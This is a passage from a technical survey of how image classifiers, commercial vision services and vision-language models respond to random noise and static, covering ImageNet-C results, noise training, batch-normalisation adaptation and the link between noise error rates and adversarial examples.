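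Clipping also moves an image off its ray, so the theorem doesn't apply to the clipped images. The colour networks were still confident on these mostly white images, but that is a separate finding and is not evidence that growth along the ray matters for valid pictures.

The same limit applies to Inception V3, except that distance is measured from mid-grey instead of black. No valid image is more than about 1.73 times as far from mid-grey as full-range static. With 1,000 classes, 99.9% confidence requires the top logit to lead the others by 13.8, if the others are equal. The blog post described earlier implies a lead of about 3.0 for Inception on noise that already covered nearly the full range. If that lead grew in proportion to contrast, contrast would have to rise 4.6-fold, which is more than valid pixel values allow. The estimate is rough, because the blog post cropped its images to the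 wrong size and because ReLUs that switch on or off as contrast rises change how fast the lead grows. But it gives no reason to expect near-certainty from Inception V3 on ordinary static.

### Drift towards a constant answer

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) made inputs less familiar by rotating digits, adding noise or blur to photographs and replacing photographs with sketches, rather than by multiplying inputs by a growing factor. They then compared the networks' outputs with the best constant answer, the single output that gives the lowest average training loss when a network has to ignore its input. For an ordinary classifier, this is each class's share of the training data. ImageNet has 1,000 classes with similar numbers of photographs, so each class would get about 0.001.

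The experiments covered eight datasets, including photographs, skin lesions, faces and product reviews, with convolutional networks for the images and a transformer for the text. To measure how unfamiliar the test inputs were, Kang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish them from training inputs. Its average score was 0.5 when it could not distinguish them and 1 when it always could. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, to measure the gap between a network's output and the best constant answer. This gap tended to be smaller when the test inputs were easier to distinguish from the training inputs. The pattern held for a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes and tested on sketches and artistic renditions of the same kinds of objects.

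Kang and colleagues tested whether networks move towards a cautious constant answer on unfamiliar inputs or simply produce smaller outputs, which a softmax turns into nearly equal probabilities. They used networks that output a mean and a variance. The predicted variance rose on unfamiliar inputs, as expected under the first explanation, whereas shrinking outputs would have lowered it.

In their explanation, each layer multiplies its incoming features by a matrix of weights and adds biases, learned constants that don't depend on the input. After training, the matrix responds strongly to the few directions in feature space in which the features of training images mostly lie. Features of an unfamiliar image point partly in other directions, so the layer passes on less of them. This loss builds up from layer to layer until the biases largely determine the output.

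Measurements on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks support each step. With more rotation or noise, a smaller share of the features lay in the directions that the next weight matrix responds to, and the signal in the later layers weakened. When Kang and colleagues set the features in a late layer to zero, so that the biases alone determined the output, the output was close to the best constant answer. They found the same trends in the ImageNet network and in smaller networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither.

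Training never sets the features to zero, so nothing guarantees that the biases alone will reproduce each class's share of the training data. Kang and colleagues offer a partial argument for why they do. In a simplified two-class network, the training images closest to the decision boundary determine the final bias. If those images contain the two classes in the same proportions as the whole training set, the bias approximates the best constant answer.

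### Feature norm and the number of classes

The length of the feature vector, or feature norm, would help explain why networks with 1,000 classes are so much less confident on static than those with ten. Inception V3 computes its logits from 2,048 features. If an image gives one class's logit a lead of 9.1 over the others, the lead that minimizes the training loss under label smoothing, confidence is 0.90. Ignoring the last layer's biases, halving every feature halves the lead to 4.55, and confidence drops to 0.087. With ten classes, the same change lowers confidence only from 0.999 to 0.91.

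Moderate shrinkage of the features would therefore be enough to produce the value of 0.084 that Hechtlinger and colleagues measured for Inception-v4. The calculation can't show whether static halves the feature norm in an Inception network, and the direction of the features also matters.

Other work supports the general pattern. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) reports that the features of unfamiliar images tend to lie closer to zero than those of familiar ones, even in networks trained with the ordinary classification loss. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that simple synthetic test images can produce fairly small feature norms in most ImageNet models. Small norms can also mislead a detector that flags images whose features lie far from those of the training classes. In the same paper, when researchers halved the feature norms of unfamiliar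 images, such a detector accepted all of them as familiar.

### Where the drift stops or reverses

Kang and colleagues describe a tendency, and the noise measurements of Hein and colleagues show how incomplete it can be. If a full drift takes a network's mean confidence from its value on test images to 1/K, where K is the number of classes, then unscaled noise moved confidence 59% of the way on MNIST but only 15% of the way on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence fell from 0.949 to 0.825, where a full drift would have ended at 0.1. The noise images look nothing like photographs of frogs and trucks, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't determine how far confidence falls.

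Confidence sometimes moves away from the constant answer. Kang and colleagues altered MNIST digits to raise the network's error. By their measure, the altered digits were less familiar than the originals, but produced larger features and outputs further from the constant. A likely reason is that the alteration pushed the features into the directions that the weights respond to. Searches for fooling images may work the same way, since they also select for a strong response.

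The second exception involves noise without an attacker. Kang and colleagues tested a network that estimated age from photographs of faces. When they blurred the photographs, its estimates drifted towards the constant answer. When they added impulse noise, which replaces random pixels with extreme values, the features grew and the estimates moved further from the constant, with higher ages for noisier faces. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, noise can raise confidence whenever it resembles a feature that the network uses, and a classifier with 1,000 classes could mistake static for many different textures.

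Even if the confidence drifts all the way to the constant answer, the softmax still yields a label, so the drift helps only users who check the confidence. The constant answer also depends on the training loss. In one experiment with CIFAR-10, Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict rewards of +1 for the correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Always choosing the same one of the ten classes would be right a tenth of the time, for an average reward of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5. Declining is therefore the best constant answer, and the network declined more often as the researchers added noise to photographs of cars.

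### When each account applies

The theory of Kang and colleagues covers inputs with a length of at most 1 and ReLU networks without biases, except for one variant with a bias in the last layer. In a ReLU network without any biases, doubling the input doubles every logit. The gaps between logits therefore grow in proportion to the strength of the image, at a rate that depends on its pattern. If a photograph produces a lead of 10 and static of normal contrast produces a lead of 0.5, static with 20 times the contrast also produces a lead of 10. The same network can thus respond weakly to static, as Kang and colleagues would expect, and become certain as the static is scaled up, as the theorem implies. Biases make this scaling inexact, but they matter less as the input grows.

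Rocha and colleagues reconcile the findings differently. They argue that runaway growth occurs only in networks that have unbounded outputs and no normalisation layers, and that a softmax can't diverge. Although softmax probabilities can't exceed 1, they can still approach it, as Hein and colleagues' theorem predicts.

For each input separately, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, so making an image ten times stronger has little effect on the output. Batch normalisation doesn't do this, because it uses fixed statistics at test time. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that in fully connected networks of infinite width, a single layer normalisation keeps the expected output after training within a finite bound for every input. Without one, some training sets make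 the output grow without limit. In their experiments with small real networks, outputs grew linearly without the layer and levelled off with it.

Vision transformers generally contain such layers, while Inception V3, as Szegedy and colleagues describe it, has only batch normalisation. A network with bounded logits can still be very confident. With 1,000 classes, a logit that leads every other by 13.8 gives 99.9% confidence, and a bound can easily allow a larger lead.

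Ziomek and colleagues also suggest why runaway growth may be rare for inputs with very many dimensions. Their proof of runaway growth relies on training inputs that all point in broadly similar directions, but random directions in such a space are almost perpendicular. This argument is weaker for images, because pixel values from 0 to 1 are never negative, so photographs measured from black point in broadly similar directions.

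Some transformers can reach a constant answer for a different reason. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) analyses models that read a table of labelled examples and predict the label of a new row. These models normally give more weight to examples relevant to the new row. The paper assumes that the weights become nearly equal when a row is far from all the examples, and proves that the model then gives the same prediction for every such row. That prediction need not be evenly spread over the classes.

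When an image differs from Inception V3's training data in practice, the difference is usually in its pattern, because a camera can't exceed the pixel range, though a programming mistake can. Keras users need to rescale their images before passing them to the network. Someone who forgets and passes raw values from 0 to 255 raises the contrast by a factor of 127.5 and also shifts the brightness. The network still returns a label, even though that factor is several times larger than the medians of 1.5 to 28.1 for normally trained networks in the scaling test.

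## Inception V3 on photographs with random noise added

Inception V3 loses nearly half of its accuracy on photographs when random noise is added, even though the noise isn't chosen to cause errors. The version that Ford and colleagues trained labelled 75.9% of clean ImageNet test photographs correctly, but averaged only 40.3% across five strengths of added Gaussian noise.

### Noise among other kinds of damage

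The noise test is part of ImageNet-C, a benchmark that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2018. It consists of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs damaged in 15 ways, each at five severities. Three of the 15 are Gaussian noise, impulse noise and shot noise, which imitates the grain of pictures taken in dim light. The rest include fog, low contrast, heavy JPEG compression and several kinds of blur.

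Ford and colleagues tested Inception V3 on 12 of the 15 kinds of damage, altering each photograph in the computer's memory just before the network classified it. The network's 75.9% accuracy on clean photographs doesn't show how much its accuracy varied with the kind and severity of damage. Average accuracy was between 38% and 40% on all three kinds of noise, 31.6% on zoom blur, and 26.4% on glass blur, which makes a scene look as if it were behind frosted glass. Changes in brightness lowered it much less, to 68.6%. With reduced contrast, accuracy fell from 68.2% at the mildest severity to 9.7% at the severest.

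### Training on noisy photographs

An obvious remedy is to add noise during training. Ford and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every training photograph, drawing σ for each one at random between 0 and an upper limit. With a limit of 0.4, accuracy on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise rose from 40.3% to 67.5%, but accuracy on clean photographs fell by 1.7 percentage points.

They repeated this with other limits. They tested each network in the table on noise like the noise it was trained on, so the values in the last column fall mainly because the test gets harder.

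| Upper limit of σ in training | Accuracy on clean photographs | Accuracy on noisy photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no noise) | 75.9% | not reported |
| 0.1 | 75.5% | 73.9% |
| 0.2 | 75.2% | 70.9% |
| 0.4 | 74.2% | 65.2% |
| 0.6 | 73.3% | 59.7% |
| 0.8 | 72.4% | 54.0% |

The gain carried over to noise the network had never trained on. Accuracy rose from 38.7% to 67.5% on shot noise and from 38.0% to 66.4% on impulse noise. It also rose on blurred and pixelated photographs, though usually by less.

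Noise training reduced accuracy on images with fog or low contrast. Accuracy fell from 51.0% to 39.6% in the most severe fog, and from 30.7% to 17.3% at the second-highest severity of reduced contrast. A plausible reason is that fog and low contrast make the differences between neighbouring pixels small, and a network that has learned to ignore small fluctuations as noise may also ignore faint outlines. The effect was much larger on CIFAR-10, where noise training with a limit of 0.4 cut accuracy at the most severe contrast setting from 85.7% to 18.0%. Adversarial training, which uses images deliberately altered to cause errors, cut it to 55.3%.

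Training on noisy images doesn't make a network fully robust to that noise, either. A CIFAR-10 network trained with σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy versions of its training images but 77.5% on noisy versions of new ones. Learning to classify noisy versions of particular images is evidently much easier than learning to recognize the same kinds of objects in new noisy images.

### Saving the noisy pictures as JPEG files

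Most of the noise-trained Inception V3's improvement on noise disappeared when it was tested on the published ImageNet-C files, which are JPEGs. JPEG compression discards some fine detail. On the most severe Gaussian noise, the network was 57% accurate when Ford and colleagues applied the noise in memory and 10% accurate on the published files. They show one photograph that the network labelled "space shuttle" with 99% confidence before compression and "submarine" with 52% confidence after it, though a person would struggle to see any difference between the two versions.

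The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five severities, for the ordinary network and the one trained with noise up to σ = 0.4.

| Damage | Ordinary, in memory | Noise-trained, in memory | Ordinary, JPEG files | Noise-trained, JPEG files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3 | 67.5 | 36.6 | 40.3 |
| Shot noise | 38.7 | 67.5 | 34.3 | 38.8 |
| Impulse noise | 38.0 | 66.4 | 34.7 | 37.7 |
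| Defocus blur | 40.3 | 43.4 | 31.1 | 32.9 |
| Glass blur | 26.4 | 39.4 | 19.3 | 29.8 |
| Fog | 60.0 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 52.3 |
| Contrast | 45.2 | 39.0 | 35.9 | 35.8 |

Noise training raised accuracy on Gaussian noise by 27 points when the images were tested in memory, but by less than 4 when they were read from the compressed files. The average loss of accuracy it caused on fog and contrast also disappeared. The combination of noise and compression caused the failure, rather than compression alone, because the noise-trained network did better than the ordinary one on clean photographs that were heavily compressed (63.6% against 56.2%).

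JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8×8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of wave patterns and rounds off the strength of each pattern, usually most coarsely for the finest ones. After this, the random values of neighbouring pixels are no longer independent. The network had probably learned to cancel out independent noise in particular, and compressed noise has a different texture. Whatever the exact mechanism, the network's robustness to Gaussian noise depended on whether the noisy images were compressed. Many cameras save JPEG files by default, so the lower-scoring version of the test may be closer to ordinary use. In a camera, however, the noise arises before other processing steps that the benchmark leaves out.

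### Noise and the stored statistics of batch normalisation

Part of the loss of accuracy comes from the batch normalisation layers. At test time, these layers use fixed means and variances computed from clean training photographs. Noise changes the actual means and variances, so the stored values no longer match them.

A feature that subtracts one pixel's value from its neighbour's is a crude edge detector. Suppose that on clean photographs this difference has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Noise with σ = 0.1 adds an independent random number to each pixel, which raises the variance of the difference by 2 × 0.1² = 0.02, from 0.0025 to 0.0225. The standard deviation triples to 0.15. The layer still divides by 0.05, so its output has a standard deviation of 3 instead of the 1 that later layers were trained on.

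The ReLU that follows turns this wider spread into a higher mean. If the values follow a bell curve centred on zero, setting the negative ones to zero gives a mean of about 0.4 times the standard deviation. The mean therefore rises from 0.4 to 1.2, and the next convolution receives inputs that are too large on average as well as too variable.

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, replaced the stored statistics with new ones computed from the damaged photographs themselves. This requires neither labels nor retraining. When only a few damaged photographs are available, their statistics are unreliable, so the method blends old and new:

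mean used = (N × stored mean + n × new mean) / (N + n),

and likewise for the variance. Here n is the number of damaged photographs and N sets how much the stored value counts, as if it came from N photographs.

ResNet-50's average accuracy over all of ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 50.7% when the new statistics came from all 50,000 photographs with the same damage, and to 48.6% when they came from batches of eight. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) independently found a similar rise, from 39.2% to 48.7%, and reported that about 32 photographs are enough for a large gain. Schneider and colleagues also tested the 25 pretrained networks in PyTorch's library, including Inception V3, and every family of architectures improved.

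Their figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that changes in means and variances explain most of the damage. ResNet-50 scores about 76% on clean photographs and, on average, 37 points lower on damaged ones. New statistics recover 11.5 of those points, less than a third. Some of the remaining loss may be unavoidable, because severe damage destroys information. But the recovery shows that many of the features the network relies on are still present in the damaged photographs, and that later layers fail to use them because the values arrive on the wrong scale.

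Removing batch normalisation doesn't solve the problem. Schneider and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 without it and measured their mean corruption error, which divides a network's error on each kind of damage by AlexNet's error on the same damage and averages the results. Lower scores are better. These versions scored about 72%, compared with 76.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 62.2% for the ordinary network with new statistics. Noise presumably shifts the values in networks without batch normalisation too, but they have no stored statistics to correct.

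The correction works only if the photographs in a batch share the same damage. With all kinds and severities shuffled together, it lowered the error rate only from 61.1% to 60.9%. The batch also needs a mixture of objects, because statistics from a camera pointed at identical bottles on a conveyor belt would reflect the bottles as much as the noise. The method therefore suits a hospital scanner with a constant defect and varied patients better than a service where strangers upload single pictures, although blending gave a small gain even with one photograph.

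New statistics also helped networks already trained for robustness. The accuracies below are averages over all of ImageNet-C. AugMix and DeepAugment alter the training photographs, and ResNeXt-101 is a larger relative of ResNet-50.

| Network and training | Stored statistics | New statistics |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 39.2% | 50.7% |
| ResNet-50, noise chosen to cause errors | 50.4% | 58.0% |
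| ResNet-50, AugMix | 48.3% | 59.8% |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 58.1% | 64.5% |
| ResNeXt-101, DeepAugment and AugMix | 65.2% | 70.3% |

These results are from 2020 and don't indicate how the best classifiers of 2026 would score. They do include an early sign that much larger training sets change the results. A ResNeXt-101 pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images had a mean corruption error of 45.7% with its stored statistics, and new statistics raised it slightly, to 47.3%.

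### People and networks on the same noisy pictures

Heavy noise removes information, so any viewer will lose some accuracy. Comparing networks with people gives a rough idea of how much of the networks' loss is avoidable.

In *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, Dodge and Karam (2017) tested Inception V3, VGG16 and ResNet-50 against 15 people recruited online. Both the people and the networks had to tell apart ten dog breeds from ImageNet. Participants first looked through 250 clean examples, which they could consult again during the test. They averaged 92.9% on clean validation pictures, excluding one person who scored 8%. Dodge and Karam gave the networks, already trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a new final layer with ten outputs and trained that layer on the same 250 pictures.

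The noise ranged from σ = 40 to σ = 200 on the scale from 0 to 255, or from about 0.16 to 0.78 on the scale from 0 to 1. Dodge and Karam chose these extreme values because people in a preliminary test still did well at σ = 100. Each test picture appeared first with the heaviest noise, then with less after each wrong answer, so that people couldn't rely on their memory of a clearer view of the same dog. A correct answer also counted for all the milder levels. Dodge and Karam tested the networks under the same rules.

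People and networks performed about equally well on clean pictures, but people did far better on noisy and blurred ones. Additional training on noisy pictures only narrowed the gap. Noise hurt the networks more than blur did, while people had more trouble with blur. At high noise levels, the networks without noise training put most pictures into one or two breeds, much as the ImageNet classifiers described earlier put static into a few classes. The networks' mistakes correlated little with people's.

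*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) estimated how much noise reduces accuracy to 50% and found that people tolerated more than AlexNet, GoogLeNet or VGG-16. Geirhos (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, extended the comparison to twelve kinds of degradation and about 83,000 human trials. People were more robust than ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet to nearly all twelve kinds.

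In Geirhos's experiments, networks trained directly on a type of distortion consistently beat people on that exact type, which seems to contradict Dodge and Karam. A likely explanation is the amount of training, since Dodge and Karam used only 25 pictures of each breed for their noise training. If so, networks can outperform people on noisy pictures, and the gap Dodge and Karam measured reflects a lack of suitable training more than an inability of convolutional networks to handle noise.

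However, Geirhos found that training a network on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, didn't prepare it for uniform noise, or vice versa. But when Ford and colleagues trained Inception V3 on Gaussian noise, it improved by 28 points on impulse noise, which is similar to salt-and-pepper noise. Training on a continuous range of strengths may have helped it generalise. The same network gained only 3 points on impulse noise when the pictures were JPEG files. Both studies suggest that a network can do well on one kind of noise and still fail on another that looks almost the same to a person, a weakness that people share to a much smaller degree.

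### From random errors to the nearest error

Adversarial examples are images deliberately altered to make a network err. Ford and colleagues argue that they should be expected to lie as close to the original photographs as they do, given how often the networks err on random noise. Many researchers had found this closeness surprising.

The argument is simplest for a classifier with a flat decision boundary. Let x be a correctly classified image and d its distance from the boundary. Every image on the far side is an error. Now add Gaussian noise of strength σ to every pixel value. Most of this noise moves the image parallel to the boundary, which has no effect on the label. Only the movement straight towards the boundary matters, and this is a single random number from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The noisy image is an error if that number exceeds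 d. The error rate is therefore

μ = Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below t. Solving for the distance gives

d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ).

If 1% of noisy versions are errors and σ = 0.1, the nearest error is at a distance of −σΦ⁻¹(0.01) ≈ 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23.

The noisy images are typically much further from the original image than the nearest error is. With n pixel values, the typical length of the noise is σ√n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so noise with σ = 0.1 typically has a length of 5.54, about 24 times the distance of 0.23 to the nearest error. Inception V3 takes 268,203 values, so the typical length is about 52, more than 220 times the same distance. A change of length 0.23 alters each value by about one step on the scale from 0 to 255 when spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, and by about a ninth of a step when spread evenly over Inception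 V3's input.

So a model with a modest error rate under strong random noise also misclassifies images that differ from the original photograph by too little to see. This requires only a large number of pixels, not an unusually shaped decision boundary.

The formula assumes a flat boundary, which real networks don't have, so Ford and colleagues tested it. For each test image, they estimated the noise strength at which the network misclassifies 1% of noisy versions. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the image slightly to raise the network's loss, while keeping it within a set distance of the original. Most images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were close to the line that the formula predicts. The largest departures came from an adversarially trained network, whose nearest errors were further away than predicted.

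Results for individual images can differ considerably from the prediction. With σ = 0.08, the ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the noisy versions of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. From that rate, the formula predicts such an error at a distance of 0.246, and a search aimed at "miniature poodle" found one at 0.189. A search that accepted any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. Random noise thus gave a fair estimate of the distance to the poodle error but missed the indri error, which was at about a tenth of the predicted distance.

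### A bound without assumptions about the network

A theorem known as the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality makes part of the argument rigorous for boundaries of any shape. It concerns the noisy images instead of the clean one. Let μ be the share of noisy versions of an image that are errors, with μ below one half. The median distance from a noisy version to the nearest error is then at most

−σ × Φ⁻¹(μ).

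This is the same expression as before, but it is now an upper limit for every error set, because among all sets that a Gaussian sample hits with probability μ, a set with a flat boundary keeps the other samples as far away as possible. If the errors have any other shape, more of the correctly classified noisy images lie close to an error. When the network errs on half or more of the noisy versions, the median distance to an error is zero.

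Ford and colleagues compared five networks with this limit. For each test image, they generated 1,000 noisy versions, searched for the nearest error to each and took the median distance. The medians were already close to the limit, so a better-shaped boundary could increase the distance only slightly at a given error rate. A larger increase requires a lower error rate in noise, which is largely how adversarial training on CIFAR-10 had worked.

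Larger distances require far lower error rates. Even with noise as strong as σ = 0.6, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest errors to be at a distance of more than 5. Networks trained with noise have much higher error rates than that. For a CIFAR-10 network trained and tested with σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images still had an error rate of at least one in a thousand.

Ford and colleagues therefore propose testing supposed defences against attacks by measuring the error rate on noisy images, which takes little computation. The abstract of the published conference version includes this recommendation. Searching for the nearest error takes a lot of computation, and a defence can seem to work only because it obstructs the search. This was true of several published defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing of the input. None of the defences examined improved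 accuracy in Gaussian noise, so a noise test would have raised suspicion.

The noise test can also mislead. An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small changes to every pixel, yet its accuracy under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute this to MNIST's digits being almost purely black and white, which lets a network erase small changes by rounding every pixel to black or white. The resulting decision boundary is far from flat, so the error rate under noise no longer indicates how close the nearest errors are.

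### When random noise reveals nothing

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that a network can withstand large random noise and still be vulnerable to tiny deliberate changes, so testing with noise is an inefficient way to detect this vulnerability.

Their model has two classes of data, each spread through a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, with a flat boundary halfway between the two centres. Each centre is a small distance ε from the boundary, so the balls overlap almost completely. Such a classifier would often be wrong in three dimensions. But when n is large, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any plane through its centre, so nearly every data point is on the correct side of the boundary and about ε from it. The classifier is therefore accurate, but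 an attacker can make it misclassify a typical point with a change only slightly longer than ε. Random noise is unlikely to push the point across the boundary, because almost all of the noise runs parallel to it.

The expanded journal version by Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) adds a theorem for a single image at distance ε from a flat boundary. If the noise comes uniformly from a ball of radius δ around the image, the probability of crossing the boundary is at most

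½ × (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

For a CIFAR-10 image and noise ten times as long as the distance to the boundary, this probability is about one in ten million. It shrinks exponentially as n grows if the ratio of δ to ε stays fixed.

They also tested real networks. For CIFAR-10, they trained a separate network for each pair of classes. In a typical pair, a small deliberate change could fool the network on about 90% of the test images. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each of those images. With random changes up to five times as large as the successful attack, only 2.6% of the images were misclassified even once. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the figure was 2.5% with changes up to ten times as large.

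On CIFAR-10 with changes up to ten times as long, however, 41% of the images had at least one error in 2,000 tries. If the boundary were flat and at the measured distance, each try would have a one in ten million chance of an error, so almost no images would have one. The measured distance is probably too large, because Sutton and colleagues searched along a single direction for each image, which gives only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error. If the true distance were 60% of the measured one, a flat boundary would produce at least one error in 2,000 tries for more than half of the images. Curved boundaries could also contribute to the errors.

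### How far the two accounts conflict

Ford and colleagues and Sutton and colleagues describe the same probability of crossing a flat boundary, but they measure noise differently. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.1 is 24 times as long as the distance to an error 0.23 away, although it sounds weak, and 1% of the noisy images cross the boundary. When the noise is only five or ten times as long as that distance, crossings are extremely rare. For Inception V3's larger input, the noise would have to be more than 220 times as long as the distance to the error for 1% of the noisy images to cross.

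Ford and colleagues infer from errors found in noise that others lie nearby, while Sutton and colleagues show that finding no errors in noise doesn't rule out errors nearby. The two claims are compatible. Suppose a tester adds noise with σ = 0.1 to an image 2,000 times and sees no error. The true error rate is then probably below about 0.15%. If the boundary is flat, the nearest error is at least 0.30 away, which is a small distance compared with the noise's length of 5.5. If the boundary isn't flat, the test doesn't guarantee any minimum distance.

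Stronger noise makes the test more sensitive. With σ = 0.1, a flat boundary at distance 1 gives an error rate of about 10⁻²³, which is too low to detect by sampling. With σ = 0.5, the rate is 2.3%. The exponential growth in sampling that Sutton and colleagues describe applies when the length of the noise vector stays fixed as the number of pixels grows. With a fixed σ, the length grows too, and the probability of crossing a flat boundary doesn't depend on the number of pixels. But if the noise is strong enough to hide the object, an error no longer indicates a fault.

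Ford and colleagues found that noise training moderately improved resistance to attacks, while Sutton and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 it had little effect on resistance and greatly reduced accuracy. Much of this disagreement may come from their different measures. Sutton and colleagues counted the share of images for which any attack up to a length of 5 succeeded, and their typical successful attack on an ordinary network had a length of around 1. Noise training could therefore double the distance to the nearest error for every image without changing that share. Sutton and colleagues also trained with noise of up to ±1 per pixel value, enough to turn black into white, so some loss of accuracy was to be expected.

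Accuracy in noise matters directly to someone who uses Inception V3 without fear of attackers, whatever it implies about the nearest error. If attackers are expected, the ordinary network's 60% error rate on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise is enough to rule out security. Passing the same test would not show that a network is secure, because it could still have an error as close to a photograph as the "indri" error was to the panda.

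## Commercial vision services and multimodal models given noisy or empty images

Customers of a commercial vision service can't retrain its network or recompute its stored statistics. In 2017, random noise was enough to make Google's service return unrelated labels. Newer models that give text answers to questions about images lose less accuracy on noisy photographs, but they often describe objects when the image is blank or missing.

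### Google's Cloud Vision API

Google's Cloud Vision API takes an image and returns labels, along with any faces and text it finds. Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, tested it through its demonstration website. They mainly used impulse noise, setting each colour value to 0 or 255 with a chosen probability. They started at 5% and added 5 points at a time until the service returned completely different labels or stopped finding the face or text.

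Changing the service's labels for 100 ImageNet photographs took 14.25% noise on average, and 35% was always enough. A teapot became "Biology" at 10% and an airplane became "Bird" at 20%, though people could still easily recognise both. Hosseini and colleagues' formula treats a pixel's three colour values separately. If the three change independently, 14.25% noise alters about 37% of the pixels.

Faces withstood more noise, and on 40 portraits the service stopped detecting the face at an average of 23.8% noise. The evidence on text is a single image, which the service could no longer read at 35% noise. Gaussian noise had similar effects, but Hosseini and colleagues give no figures for it.

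Filtering out the noise before submitting the images mostly restored the original labels, and the service could again detect the faces and read the text. A filter can't add information about a teapot, so the noisy image must still have contained enough information to identify it.

In *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, Goodman and Wei (2019) later tested Google's service again, along with those of Amazon, Microsoft and Clarifai. They altered 100 photographs of cats and counted an error whenever the top label wasn't "cat". With Gaussian or impulse noise, error rates reached about 100% for every service except Amazon's, which labelled more than half of the altered photographs correctly. The impulse noise covered only 1% to 4% of the pixels.

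The later test counted an error as soon as "cat" lost first place, while the earlier one required every label to change, so the two results don't establish that Google's service had become more fragile since 2017. Microsoft's service recognised only 58 of the 100 cats without any noise, so noise doesn't explain all of its errors. *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) states that Google's service had become more robust in preceding years, but it tested rotation, not noise. None of these results describes the services of 2026, since a provider can replace the underlying model at any time.

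### Noisy photographs and models that answer in text

A vision-language model converts an image into a sequence of vectors, which a language model processes together with the user's question to generate an answer. Unlike Inception V3, it can answer "this is static". It can also use cues in the question, so it may answer correctly while relying little on the image.

Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, measured this help directly. They tested 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, altering the images in 49 ways, four of which were kinds of noise. They also removed the images altogether. Dividing the accuracy lost to noise by the accuracy lost without any image gives the share of the image's benefit that the noise destroys:

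share lost = (clean accuracy − noisy accuracy) / (clean accuracy − accuracy without image).

On 869 questions from MMBench, a test that depends heavily on the images, Gemma-3-12B scored 85.3% with clean images and 41.2% without images. The strongest shot noise lowered its score by 12.9 points, or 29% of the 44.1 points gained from clean images. The Qwen models lost 5.1 points, or about 11% of their gain. Inception V3 lost about half of its gain to shot noise, measured against the 0.1% accuracy expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. This comparison is rough because Saxena and colleagues set their own noise strengths and the Inception figure is an average over five strengths.

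Some alterations did much more damage than noise. Mild glass blur lowered the scores of nine of the models by 8.1 points on average, and one method of enlarging the image lowered scores by up to 34 points. Saxena and colleagues suggest this is because noise preserves the spatial relationships between neighbouring parts of the image, while blur and resampling disturb them.

Noise also caused modest losses in other tests. In *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026), the strongest noise lowered a LLaVA model's accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, from 61.9% to 57.4%. The paper's training method reduced the loss from 4.5 to 3.1 points.

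A small loss of accuracy on noisy images can mean that a model hardly uses the image. Saxena and colleagues found that clean images added only 11.9 points on average on MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level knowledge, so noise could not lower accuracy much. One small Qwen model scored slightly higher on altered images than on clean ones. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports a related effect, in which damage to the image changed models' internal features more than their answers because little of the visual information reached the answers.

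A model's confidence can also become less reliable without its accuracy falling. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 vision-language models with 19 kinds of corruption in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy but made the probabilities of the answer options a worse guide to which answers were right.

### Pure noise

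There is little evidence on how these systems respond to pure noise. The main test comes from *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark of 22,831 multiple-choice questions about photographs. Each question has five options, the last of which is always "None of the above". For the noise test, the researchers replaced every photograph with a greyscale image of uniform random pixels, so "None of the above" was the only defensible answer.

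The 20 open models in this test still chose a concrete option for nearly half of the questions, compared with 80% for random guessing. On the original photographs, they had chosen "None of the above" for only 8.2% of the questions, so the noise affected their answers, but not enough to make them reject the other options consistently.

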